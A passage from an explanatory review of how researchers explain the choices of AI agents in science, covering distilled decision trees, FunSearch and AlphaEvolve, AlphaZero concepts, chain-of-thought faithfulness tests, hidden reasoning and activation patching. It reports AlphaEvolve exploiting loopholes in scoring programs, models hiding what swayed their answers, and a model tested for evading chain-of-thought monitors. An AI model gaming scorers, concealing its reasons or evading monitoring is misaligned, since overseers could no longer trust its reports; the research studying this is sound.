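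VIPER therefore measures how much reward the tree loses with each disagreement, and these losses add up to exactly the difference in return between the tree and the network. This measure better predicts how well the tree will perform, but not how well it explains the network. If two actions are almost equally good, VIPER puts little weight on that state, and the tree may well choose differently from the network there. Researchers often ask about these choices between near-equal actions, such as why an agent measured one spot when another looked just as promising.

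A set of rules can match most of an agent's decisions and still miss the rare ones, just as a classifier can be accurate overall and still miss rare defects. If an agent at a beamline continues its scan in 950 decisions and stops it in 50, a decision tree that always outputs "continue" agrees with the agent 95% of the time but can't explain why data collection ended when it did.

She can check the decision by giving the recorded state to both the tree and the network. If they choose different actions, the tree can't explain this decision, however well it matches the network elsewhere. If they choose the same action, their choices may still depend on different parts of the state, which she can test by editing the state, as FAX does. If the tree stops because the uncertainty is below 0.1, for instance, she can raise it to 0.2 and see whether the network still stops.

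None of this matters if the laboratory uses the tree itself to make the decisions. Bastani and colleagues copied a network that played a simplified Pong into a tree of 31 nodes, then used a logic program to check whether the tree could ever lose. It found a case in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle wavers and misses it. They added one question at the top of the tree and proved that the repaired tree never loses. The original network did not fail in that case, but nobody knows whether it fails in others. The fault and the proof apply only to the tree, so a laboratory that verified a tree but kept using the network would have learned very little about the network.

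### A catalyst model that chemists could edit

In *Accelerated discovery of CO2-to-C3-hydrocarbon electrocatalysts with human-in-the-loop*, Kim, Mahesh and colleagues (2025) used a model that was readable from the start and let chemists change it during the search. They were looking for a metal catalyst that uses electricity to turn carbon dioxide into propylene, a major raw material for the chemical industry. Each candidate combined up to three of 15 elements.

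Their model was a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

g(E(*y*)) = β₀ + f₁(*x*₁) + f₂(*x*₂) + …

Here E(*y*) is the expected outcome, g converts it to a scale on which contributions can be added, and β₀ is a constant. Each f is a curve that a chemist can view on a screen. The outcome in this case was whether a composition would produce propylene faster than a set threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the constant is −2, copper contributes +1.5, indium +0.4 and a calculated surface energy −0.6. The total is −0.7, which on the usual scale for such models is a probability of 33%. A chemist who thinks the model underrates indium can drag its curve up by 1, which raises the probability to 57%.

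These contributions need no Shapley calculation, because the model itself adds them up. But a purely additive model can't represent an effect such as indium helping only alongside copper, unless someone adds a feature for the combination.

The team first tested all 15 elements alone and in all 105 equal pairs. Copper catalysts that made propylene made almost no propane, while catalysts without copper tended to make both. The chemists guessed that there were two reaction routes. They raised the curves for elements that had appeared in active catalysts, and reshaped the curves for two surface energies so that the model would favour surfaces where either route was easy. They then tested five rounds of 30 new compositions and continued to edit the model as they went. In the fourth round, the edited model identified all 10 high-performing compositions, with only 2 false positives. In the fifth,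 the team found the best catalyst, copper with 2% indium.

The edited models predicted better than the unedited ones until the last round, when the two were about equal. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the data had by then caught up with the chemists' knowledge. That is plausible, but the comparison can cover only compositions that the team tested, and the edited models had guided that choice.

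Editing also mixes the chemists' opinion with the patterns in the data, and nobody could tell the two apart from the height of the copper curve alone. The team recorded each change and the reasoning behind it, so anyone who reads the record can separate them. But the later experiments still aren't fully independent evidence for the two reaction routes, because a model that already contained that hypothesis helped to choose them.

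Huerta, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The convergent laboratory*, write that the editable approach cut the time to find the catalyst from an estimated 60 weeks to 5. They cite the catalyst paper but don't explain the 60-week estimate. This 12-fold improvement is hard to reconcile with the roughly 165-fold acceleration over conventional screening that the catalyst paper claims. About 33-fold of that comes from the robotic equipment and 5-fold from the chemists' knowledge. The equipment's contribution also depends on what is counted, since the same paper gives a 26.7-fold speed-up for the whole experimental workflow when idle time and labour are included. Edward Sargent, a corresponding author of the catalyst paper, is also an author of the later article, so the 60 weeks is not an outside estimate and is best treated as a rough guess.

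Only the factor of five relates to readability, and it measures the value of expert knowledge more than that of editable curves. The chemists might have done nearly as well by removing bad candidates from an opaque model's list. Comparing the two methods would show what the readable model added.

### Programs as the product of a search

Some agents produce readable answers even though they are opaque themselves. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), pairs a language model with a program that scores its output. FunSearch prompts the language model with a few earlier programs, favouring those that score well and, among those with equal scores, shorter ones. The language model writes a new program, the scorer runs it, and FunSearch stores it if it works. FunSearch repeats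 this process around a million times.

One problem given to FunSearch was the cap set problem. The task is to find as many lists of eight digits as possible, using only the digits 0, 1 and 2, without any three lists forming a line. Three lists form a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. The largest set known before had 496 lists, and FunSearch wrote a program that builds a set of 512.

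In a related task, the researchers discovered a symmetry by reading a program that FunSearch had written. The task was to find admissible sets, smaller objects that mathematicians use to build cap sets for very long lists. The program built an admissible set whose members have 12 coordinates, and the researchers noticed that its code treated the coordinates as four groups of three. Rotating the coordinates within a group left the set unchanged, a symmetry nobody had told FunSearch about. The researchers then restricted the search to sets with this symmetry, which made the search space far smaller, and FunSearch found a much larger set. That set raised the proven lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow from a factor of 2.2180 per extra digit to 2.2202.

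AlphaEvolve, the successor that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can rewrite whole files of code. One of its best-known results is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that follows from Volker Strassen's work of 1969. The result is a table of 2,304 coefficients. Anyone can multiply it out and confirm that it works, but nothing in the table shows why 48 multiplications are enough. The code that AlphaEvolve wrote isn't much help either, because it is a numerical search procedure, with random starting points, added noise and rounding, and shows how the computer found the coefficients rather than why they work.

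Code can be easy to read and still explain very little about its subject. How much it explains depends partly on what people ask for. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Sometimes they asked it for a program that searches for one good answer, and sometimes for a program that gives an answer for every size of the problem. The second kind has to contain a general pattern, so a mathematician can learn more from it. They also found that AlphaEvolve was good at exploiting loopholes in carelessly written scoring programs. Readable code helps people catch this, because they can often see the trick when they inspect a suspiciously good solution.

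The search's own decisions are harder to explain. FunSearch's rule for favouring one variant over another is simple enough to write down, but a higher score doesn't explain why the language model wrote that variant, or why a mediocre program ten generations earlier turned out to be a useful ancestor. This hardly matters for a cap set, since anyone can check that no three lists form a line. When the score comes from noisy measurements, the number of attempts matters again, because more attempts make it more likely that some formula will fit the noise, and that formula will look as tidy as a real law.

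### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

A trained network may also contain useful ideas that nobody has written down. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that human chess concepts can be found in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for unfamiliar concepts and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

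They treat a concept as a direction in the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each position. (Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for such directions in language models.) AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so each choice comes with a preferred line of play and several rejected ones. Let **z**⁺ be the activations at some point in the preferred line and **z**⁻ the activations at the same point in a rejected line. The method looks for a vector **v** with

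**v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻

at every step, and with as few non-zero entries as possible. The vector then stands for something that the preferred plan has more of. If the plan works by avoiding something, the inequality goes the other way. To find advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

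Most of the vectors were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions typical of the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if this helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter tested whether a concept was new. They tried to rebuild each vector from activation patterns in grandmasters' games, and then from patterns in AlphaZero's own games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

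Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Each worked through a first set, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then worked through a new set based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
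| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

The published table has 7 of 15 for the last player, but the percentage beside it fits 16. Of 13 concepts, the players improved on 8, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because 13 whole-number changes with this pattern and a total of 11 can't produce one below about 0.3. The gain would probably still be more than luck, but the evidence is weaker than reported.

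It is also unclear what the players learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's lines may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves, though they think this is less likely with players who look for such moves all the time. They compared concept puzzles with random ones when teaching the earlier version of AlphaZero, but not when teaching people. The result would have been much more convincing if a few grandmasters had studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison.

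The grandmasters also never received an explanation in words. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it at once. The pawn move leaves a weakness that makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. Schut and colleagues describe the concept only loosely, as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, and admit that it isn't obvious what its examples have in common. A chess player can use such an idea without being able to state it, but a chemist would find that harder because she has to tell other people what to test.

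An idea can be teachable and still be false. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave several language models the same reasoning text for medical calculations. Agreement among the models rose from 25% to as much as 66%, including agreement on wrong answers. In chess, AlphaZero's strength is good evidence that its ideas work, but a concept from a network that predicts superconductors, for example, would have to be tested in separate experiments.

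A network may contain a concept without using it to choose a move. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study. When they pushed AlphaZero's activations in the direction of a concept, it solved more puzzles that called for that concept. But they did this with strategic themes that people had already labelled. The evidence for the new concepts is that they distinguish the lines AlphaZero preferred from the lines it rejected, but several concepts could do that for the same move.

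## Do a language-model agent's stated reasons match what drove its choice?

Unlike AlphaZero, a language-model agent gives reasons for its choices in words, often before anyone asks, but it can state a reason that had no effect on the choice. Researchers have been testing for this since about 2023. They have found that stated reasons often leave out something that affected the choice, but also that they help an observer predict what the model will do.

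Suppose an agent has to find out which of 2,000 compounds block an enzyme, and it can use one of two assays. In the fluorescence assay, the working enzyme releases a glowing dye. In the mass spectrometry assay, which is slower but less prone to false results, an instrument weighs the molecules the enzyme has made. The agent picks fluorescence and explains that this assay is fast enough for 2,000 compounds and that none of them glow on their own. A biochemist would probably accept that explanation, but the prompt also contained an email in which the head of the laboratory said she liked the fluorescence assay. If the agent would have picked mass spectrometry without the email, its explanation leaves out the cause of its choice.

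### Why a good reason may be the wrong one

A language model learns to write explanations from text in which people justify their choices, and further training rewards answers that people like. Both teach it what a good reason for choosing an assay looks like, but neither teaches it to report what its own network has just computed. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such self-explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. It adds that a model may also give misleading reasons out of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. (People have a similar problem. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people can explain their own behaviour coherently without knowing what caused it.)

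The timing of the explanation also matters. A chain of thought can influence the choice, but an explanation requested afterwards can't, and the model writes it with the choice already in its context. If the record shows that the agent picked fluorescence, the model will produce arguments for fluorescence. Asking for the explanation in advance doesn't fully solve this, because the request can change the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites studies in which such requests made models less accurate.

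*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out that nobody has a correct explanation to compare the stated one with. Researchers therefore test the stated explanation by changing the prompt, the reasoning or the situation.

### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues made the hint test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a planted bias, such as worked examples in the prompt whose right answer was always option A, or a user suggesting an answer. The bias lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, but the models almost never mentioned it and instead wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

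To run this test on the assay agent, a researcher would compare many runs with and without the email. Suppose the agent picks fluorescence in 30 of 100 runs without the email and in 90 of 100 with it, and mentions the email in 18 of those 90. The other 72 runs shouldn't all count as unfaithful, because the agent might have picked fluorescence anyway in about 30 of them. But the email must have changed the choice in about 60 runs, and the agent mentioned it in at most 18 of those. So the email decided the choice without the agent saying so in at least 42 of the 60 runs, or 70%.

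Repeated runs are essential because the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* therefore warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence. An explanation that mentions the email doesn't always acknowledge its influence, since the agent could claim to have ignored it.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They added one of six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will report everything that affected its answer, although none of these questions involved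 an agent with tools and data.

The hint test works only if the model follows the hint. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem, because newer models follow planted hints less and less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. An agent that ignores the email has no need to acknowledge it, so researchers learn nothing about whether the agent reports its other reasons.

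### Changing the reasoning

Another approach is to alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once. They also inserted mistakes, reworded the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same when half the reasoning is missing, it didn't depend on that half. The models relied on their reasoning much more on some tasks than on others, and on most tasks the larger models relied on it less.

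A researcher could change the assay agent's statement "none of the compounds glow on their own" to "many of the compounds glow on their own" and let the agent continue from there. Glowing compounds would ruin a fluorescence assay, so if the agent still picks one, the original statement may not have influenced its choice.

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, ran this kind of test on an agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The method has four steps:

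1. Record the agent's reasoning and its answer.
2. Have a language model rewrite the first step so that it contradicts the original.
3. Let the agent produce the remaining steps and a new answer.
4. Have a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rate how similar the two answers are.

The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases and 96% of science cases, but in only 20% of mathematics cases. In one case, Khanzadeh forced the agent to start from the premise that people are not causing climate change, and its final answer barely changed. Khanzadeh calls such reasoning "theater" and concludes that what the model already knows determines its answers.

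The size of Khanzadeh's experiment is unclear, so its results warrant caution. Khanzadeh describes a dataset of 500 questions but discusses the results as an audit of 30 reasoning traces. The three percentages can't all come from 30 traces, because even with rounding they would need at least 40.

Khanzadeh's conclusion is also too strong. The agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original position. If it corrected the planted error in writing and then answered from the corrected text, its answer may well have depended on its reasoning. Giving up established climate science because of one false sentence would make it a worse assistant and no more honest. An unchanged answer can also mean the agent had a second good reason. The assay agent might stick with fluorescence because 2,000 compounds would take too long on a mass spectrometer, even though it had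 also checked whether they glow.

The low figure for mathematics makes sense, because a model can recall why the climate is warming but usually has to work out a calculation. Many research decisions probably fall in between, since an agent may know from its training which assay people normally use for an enzyme but can't recall what this morning's data showed.

Replacing the whole chain of thought, rather than one step, can have a large effect. Pal and colleagues passed reasoning between five open models, after using another model to remove any stated answer. GPT-OSS-20B got 45% of the medical calculations right with no reasoning, but only 24% with reasoning from a much smaller model. The borrowed reasoning clearly affected the answers, so we can't say that models generally ignore the reasoning they are given.

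In an agent, the text can also have effects long after the first choice. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, point out that agents store their reasoning in memory and use it to guide later actions, so an unsupported statement can spread through a run. If the assay agent writes that none of the compounds glow, it may rely on this a week later when it interprets the readings. (Yuan and colleagues call a step "faithful" if the available evidence supports it, which is a different meaning. A step can have excellent support and still have nothing to do with the choice.)

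### More complicated decisions

*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations over a long series of decisions by having six language models play poker. The models, which included GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, played against each other and against five simple programs with fixed strategies. Before each action, a model had to write a short explanation and list the beliefs behind it.

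Two auditors, a set of fixed rules and a language model, then compared the explanation with the action and with facts about the game, such as the estimated chance of winning. They labelled an explanation "rationalised" if it contradicted itself or the facts, gave an implausible justification, or left out beliefs relevant to the decision.

| Stage of the hand | Decisions | Rationalised, according to the language model | Rationalised, according to the rules |
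|---|---|---|---|
| No shared cards yet | 1,533 | 31% | 15% |
| Three shared cards | 411 | 61% | 27% |
| Four shared cards | 291 | 64% | 33% |
| Five shared cards | 192 | 65% | 39% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as situations grow more complex. For the language-model auditor, almost all of the increase in unfaithfulness comes when the first shared cards appear, with little change afterwards. Some of the increase may also come from the auditors. Wang and colleagues report that language-model audits are less reliable in the later stages. The rules labelled all 278 high-risk actions as rationalised, so their labels may have depended more on the action than on the explanation, and high-risk actions were about twice as common at the end of a hand as at the start.

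A more basic problem is that the audit checks whether an explanation fits the facts, not whether the stated reason caused the action. A player who says "I called because I expect to win" while holding a hopeless hand may be reporting the real reason for a bad decision. An assay agent that chose fluorescence because it wrongly believed its compounds didn't glow would also fail the audit if it gave that reason.

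Wang and colleagues did test causes in another experiment. Each model kept numerical ratings of its opponents, such as how aggressive they were, and the researchers changed one rating while leaving the rest of the situation alone. This changed the model's action about a quarter of the time, and almost 90% of those changes went in the expected direction. So the agents' written beliefs did influence their actions, at least when those beliefs were numbers that the software fed back to them.

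### Predicting the next choice

Mayne and colleagues make the best case for taking stated reasons seriously. They test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar situation, much like the test used to score FAX's explanations of game-playing policies. If the assay agent really chose fluorescence because it had 2,000 compounds to test, an observer can guess that it might switch to mass spectrometry for 20.

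They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on yes-or-no questions from seven datasets. One question described a patient and asked whether he had heart disease. Another described an employee and asked whether she would leave the company soon. The researchers paired each question with a second one that differed in at most two details, such as the patient's age. Five other language models then predicted the tested model's answer to the second question, first without its explanation of the first answer and then with it. The score is

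gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved. If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%.

Every model's explanations helped predictors anticipate its answers across 7,000 pairs of questions, with gains from 11% to 37%. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The conclusion was the same when the predictors saw the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. A predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's usual answers perfectly could have reached a gain of 78%, compared with the actual 36%.

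Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much by replacing each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so explanations from other families were about 90% as useful. The difference is evidence that a model's explanations contain some information about itself that other models' explanations lack, but most of the benefit seems to come from reasons that another competent model could have given. Such reasons may still be true, just as a colleague can often tell why a chemist chose an assay without asking her.

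The explanations also led all five predictors to the wrong answer in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight and said it followed a principle of not taking action when the numbers are equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Gains were lowest on these moral dilemmas, at 6% on average, and highest on diabetes diagnosis, at 43%.

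These were short questions with two possible answers, and they gave the models no obvious incentive to hide anything. The explanations of an agent that chooses among hundreds of experiments could be more or less accurate. At GPT-5.2's rate of about 8%, an agent that made 300 decisions in a campaign would give a badly misleading explanation for about 23 of them, and nothing in the text would show which ones.

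### When another model reads the explanation

A model's stated reason can also convince other models even if the first model didn't need it to reach its answer, so agreement between models doesn't show that the reason is faithful. On a general task, working out an instruction from examples, the agreement that Pal and colleagues measured rose from 54% to 62% at best, much less than on medical calculations. They also asked 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare to rate reasoning from four set-ups. The ratings followed agreement between models more closely than they followed accuracy, although four set-ups are too few to be sure.

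This matters in laboratories where one agent checks another's decisions. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) gave a DeepSeek model 400 questions that require combining several facts, each with evidence and a proposed answer, and varied only the accompanying explanation. Adding the original explanation changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point. But when they put factual errors into the explanation, 10% to 22% of the model's verdicts on whether the evidence supported the answer changed. This rose to between 34% and 55% when they told the model to check the explanation too.

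A checker may be right to reject a false explanation, but a single yes-or-no verdict can't show whether the problem is the answer or the explanation. In a test with 100 questions, Zhang and Wu asked for separate verdicts on the two. When the explanation contained wrong names or dates, the checker still found 90% of the answers supported, but only 12% of the explanations faithful to the evidence. A laboratory could likewise ask its checking agent whether fluorescence is the right assay, and separately whether the stated reasons are true.

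### What a failed hint test shows

The assay agent hid the email's effect in 42 runs, but the test didn't check the reasons it did give, so those may still be true. The number of compounds may also have influenced its choice, which the researcher can test by running the agent with 20 compounds instead of 2,000. If it then usually picks mass spectrometry, its explanation was incomplete but partly true.

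The result may not apply to other tasks either. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depends heavily on the model and the dataset. An agent could hide its deference to the head of the laboratory and still report accurately how it uses a calibration curve.

What the researcher does lose is the right to draw conclusions from silence. She can't assume that a file name, an email or the hoped-for result had no influence just because the agent never mentioned it. If she wants to guess which assay it will choose next, its stated reasons are probably worth reading. If she wants to know why it excluded three readings, a statement that the detector was faulty isn't enough, and she should check the detector. (Whether the visible reasoning is good science is a separate question, which audits of research traces address.)

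Passing a hint test is equally limited evidence, because an agent that acknowledges the planted email every time may still fail to mention an influence that nobody thought to test.

### When the reasoning is hidden

Outside researchers can no longer run some of these tests on the leading commercial models, because they can't see the full reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning to users, but the Claude 4 models return only a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Anthropic's developer page *Thinking* explains that a different model writes the summary and that no setting returns the raw text. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, return even the summary only on request. OpenAI also shows users only summaries of o3's and o4-mini's reasoning, according to its guide *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*.

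A summary of the reasoning makes the hint test harder to interpret. If the assay agent's summary doesn't mention the email, the agent may have left it out of its reasoning, or the summarising model may have dropped it as a minor detail. A researcher also can't change a step of reasoning she never receives. She can still measure whether the email changes the choice, and whether the stated reasons help predict the next choice, since neither test requires the raw text. To run all the tests, she needs an open-weight model she can run herself, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how software can pass on the raw text, which the company's hosted models do not provide.

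The companies can read the raw text, but it may be becoming less informative even to them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone who reads its reasoning is less able to detect behaviour of concern. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall. OpenAI nevertheless concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. It now recommends a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, for most reasoning work, so these findings may not describe the model a laboratory is using.

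Changes in model design could further reduce the amount of readable reasoning. Astra uses a looped design, which runs the same layers of the network several times, so the model can do more computation without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique much further. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo of the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

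## What do internal activity and self-reports reveal about a choice?

Rerunning the assay agent without the email from the head of the laboratory showed that the email affected the choice, but not how. Anyone who has a model's weights can look for the answer inside the network, because software can record and change the numbers that make up its internal activity. It is hard, however, to distinguish information that affected the choice from information that the network merely contains.

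### Reading what a network contains

A language model keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token in its input. Every layer reads these lists and adds to them. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's list into a score for each possible next token.

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, trained to predict some property from a network's activations. A researcher could train one to predict whether the laboratory head in a prompt prefers fluorescence or mass spectrometry. If the probe classifies 95% of new prompts correctly, the activations contain information about that preference. But the probe can't show that the preference affected the choice, because a network carries a lot of information that it never uses for a given output.

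The same gap appears in protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences as other language models learn from text. These models use attention links to pass information between positions in a sequence. *From conservation scores to language models* reports that up to 63% of the strong links connect amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. The article warns that this doesn't prove the models rely on structure for their predictions.

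A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second network that re-expresses the activations as many more features, only a few of which are active at a time. In an example from MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, 480 neurons become about 20,000 features. Each of the original neurons responds to several unrelated things, and the extra room lets the autoencoder separate them. It rebuilds the activations *h* as a sum:

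*h* ≈ *b* + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *z* is the strength of one feature, and each *d* is that feature's direction in activation space. People or language models then label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

Activation is evidence that a feature is present, but not that it affected the model's choice. To test its effect, researchers can steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to *h* and checking whether the output changes. Steering shows what amplifying the feature can do, but to explain a past choice, researchers have to remove the feature from the original run and check whether the model chooses differently.

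### Patching a choice between two assays

Activation patching tests more directly whether a model uses the information in its activations. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies some activations from one run into the same place in the other, and checks whether the output changes.

Suppose the assay agent has to name an assay without reasoning first. One prompt contains the email from the head of the laboratory, and the other contains an equally long email about parking, so that the remaining tokens line up. As in the earlier example, the agent picks fluorescence with 90% probability when the prompt includes her preference and 30% when it doesn't.

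A probe detects the researcher's preference at two places in a middle layer of the network. Place A is the last token before the answer, and place B is the end of a sentence about the compounds. She copies the activations at each place, one at a time, into the run with the parking email and measures the effect in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is the difference between the model's scores for the two assays. The numbers are invented.

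| Run | Probability of fluorescence | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Parking email | 30% | −0.85 |
| Preference email | 90% | 2.20 |
| Parking email, with activations copied at A | 80% | 1.39 |
| Parking email, with activations copied at B | 31% | −0.80 |

The preference email raises the log-odds by 3.05. Copying the activations at A raises them by 2.24 (73% of the full effect), while copying those at B raises them by only 0.05 (2%). The preference is present at both places, but only the activations at A have much influence on the choice.

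She should also patch in the other direction, by copying A from the parking run into the run with the preference email. If the agent still picks fluorescence 85% of the time, the email must also affect the choice through something other than A.

The activations at A might represent the head's preference or an answer that the model has already computed. To find out, the researcher can copy them into a run where the prompt asks which assay the head likes less. The patch should push the model towards mass spectrometry if A carries her preference, and towards fluorescence if A carries the answer.

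### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how a prompt leads to an output through many features at once. To build one, researchers train transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders. A transcoder uses a small number of active features to imitate the part of a layer that processes each token separately. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, explains that the connection between two features along a path through these parts is a fixed number. If the connection is 0.3, an earlier feature with a strength of 2 adds 0.6 to the later one. The researchers draw features as nodes and contributions as arrows, and drop the weakest.

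Attention also moves information between tokens, and its pattern changes with the prompt. *DifFRACT* holds this pattern fixed, so each graph applies to a single prompt. This is suitable for explaining one decision, but the same graph may not explain the next one.

A feature in one layer may influence many later layers, and separate transcoders would show it as several nodes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes a cross-layer transcoder, in which an early feature can contribute directly to the output of later layers. This reduces the number of duplicate nodes in the graph.

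The graph describes the transcoders, which only approximate the network. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore includes an error node for whatever a transcoder failed to reproduce. If half of the score for fluorescence comes through error nodes, the graph leaves half of the choice unexplained. The arrows also remain hypotheses about the original network until someone suppresses the features there and the output changes as the graph predicts.

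### Features in protein models

In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders and transcoders on ESM2, a protein language model. Many of the features matched terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes and proteins do. Claude labelled the features, many of which corresponded to particular protein families or to functions such as the sense of smell. In every autoencoder and transcoder the team trained, the features were more interpretable than ESM2's own neurons.

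These results show that the features match existing biological knowledge. MIT News makes the larger claim that the technique shows which features a model uses to make predictions. A match alone can't establish that, because ESM2 might represent a protein's family and still base a given prediction on something else.

The match itself seems reliable, since another team had found much the same thing. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) identified up to 2,548 interpretable features per layer in ESM-2, which correlated with up to 143 known concepts, such as binding sites.

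*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares the model's features with laboratory measurements of the effects of many mutations. Proteins lost more function when a mutation silenced a feature at more positions. Such features seem to track something that matters to the protein, which is useful to a biologist, but this correlation isn't evidence of what ESM-2 used for a prediction.

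*Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (2026) comes closer to showing that a model uses its internal features. Its method, ProtoMech, builds a replacement for ESM2 that recovers 82–89% of the original's performance. Small circuits that use less than 1% of the features keep up to 79% of the model's accuracy. Steering along these circuits produced better protein designs than baseline methods in more than 70% of cases, so they do affect what the model produces. But the performance figures are averages, and the replacement could still fail on a particular protein of interest. It could also reach the same prediction as ESM2 through a different computation.

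Feature labels can also fail outside the examples that suggested them. The developers of Evo 2, a language model for DNA, reported a feature that responds to prophages, which are viral sequences inside bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA* describes an independent test in which the feature marked prophages cleanly in some genomes but gave noisy or misplaced signals in others. The feature's average score was 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier built on the same model. A researcher who explains a prediction by saying "the prophage feature was active" should therefore check that the label holds for that genome.

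### Agents that look for features

Interpreting features takes a lot of expert time. *SAESCIENTIST-BENCH* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do it. Ten agents were given 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or clinical symptoms. For each concept, the agent had to pick one of 131,072 features in a layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model. It could write its own test texts and see which features they activated. Tan and colleagues compared its choice with an "expert" baseline of curated features from Neuronpedia, a public collection, rather than with live human competitors.

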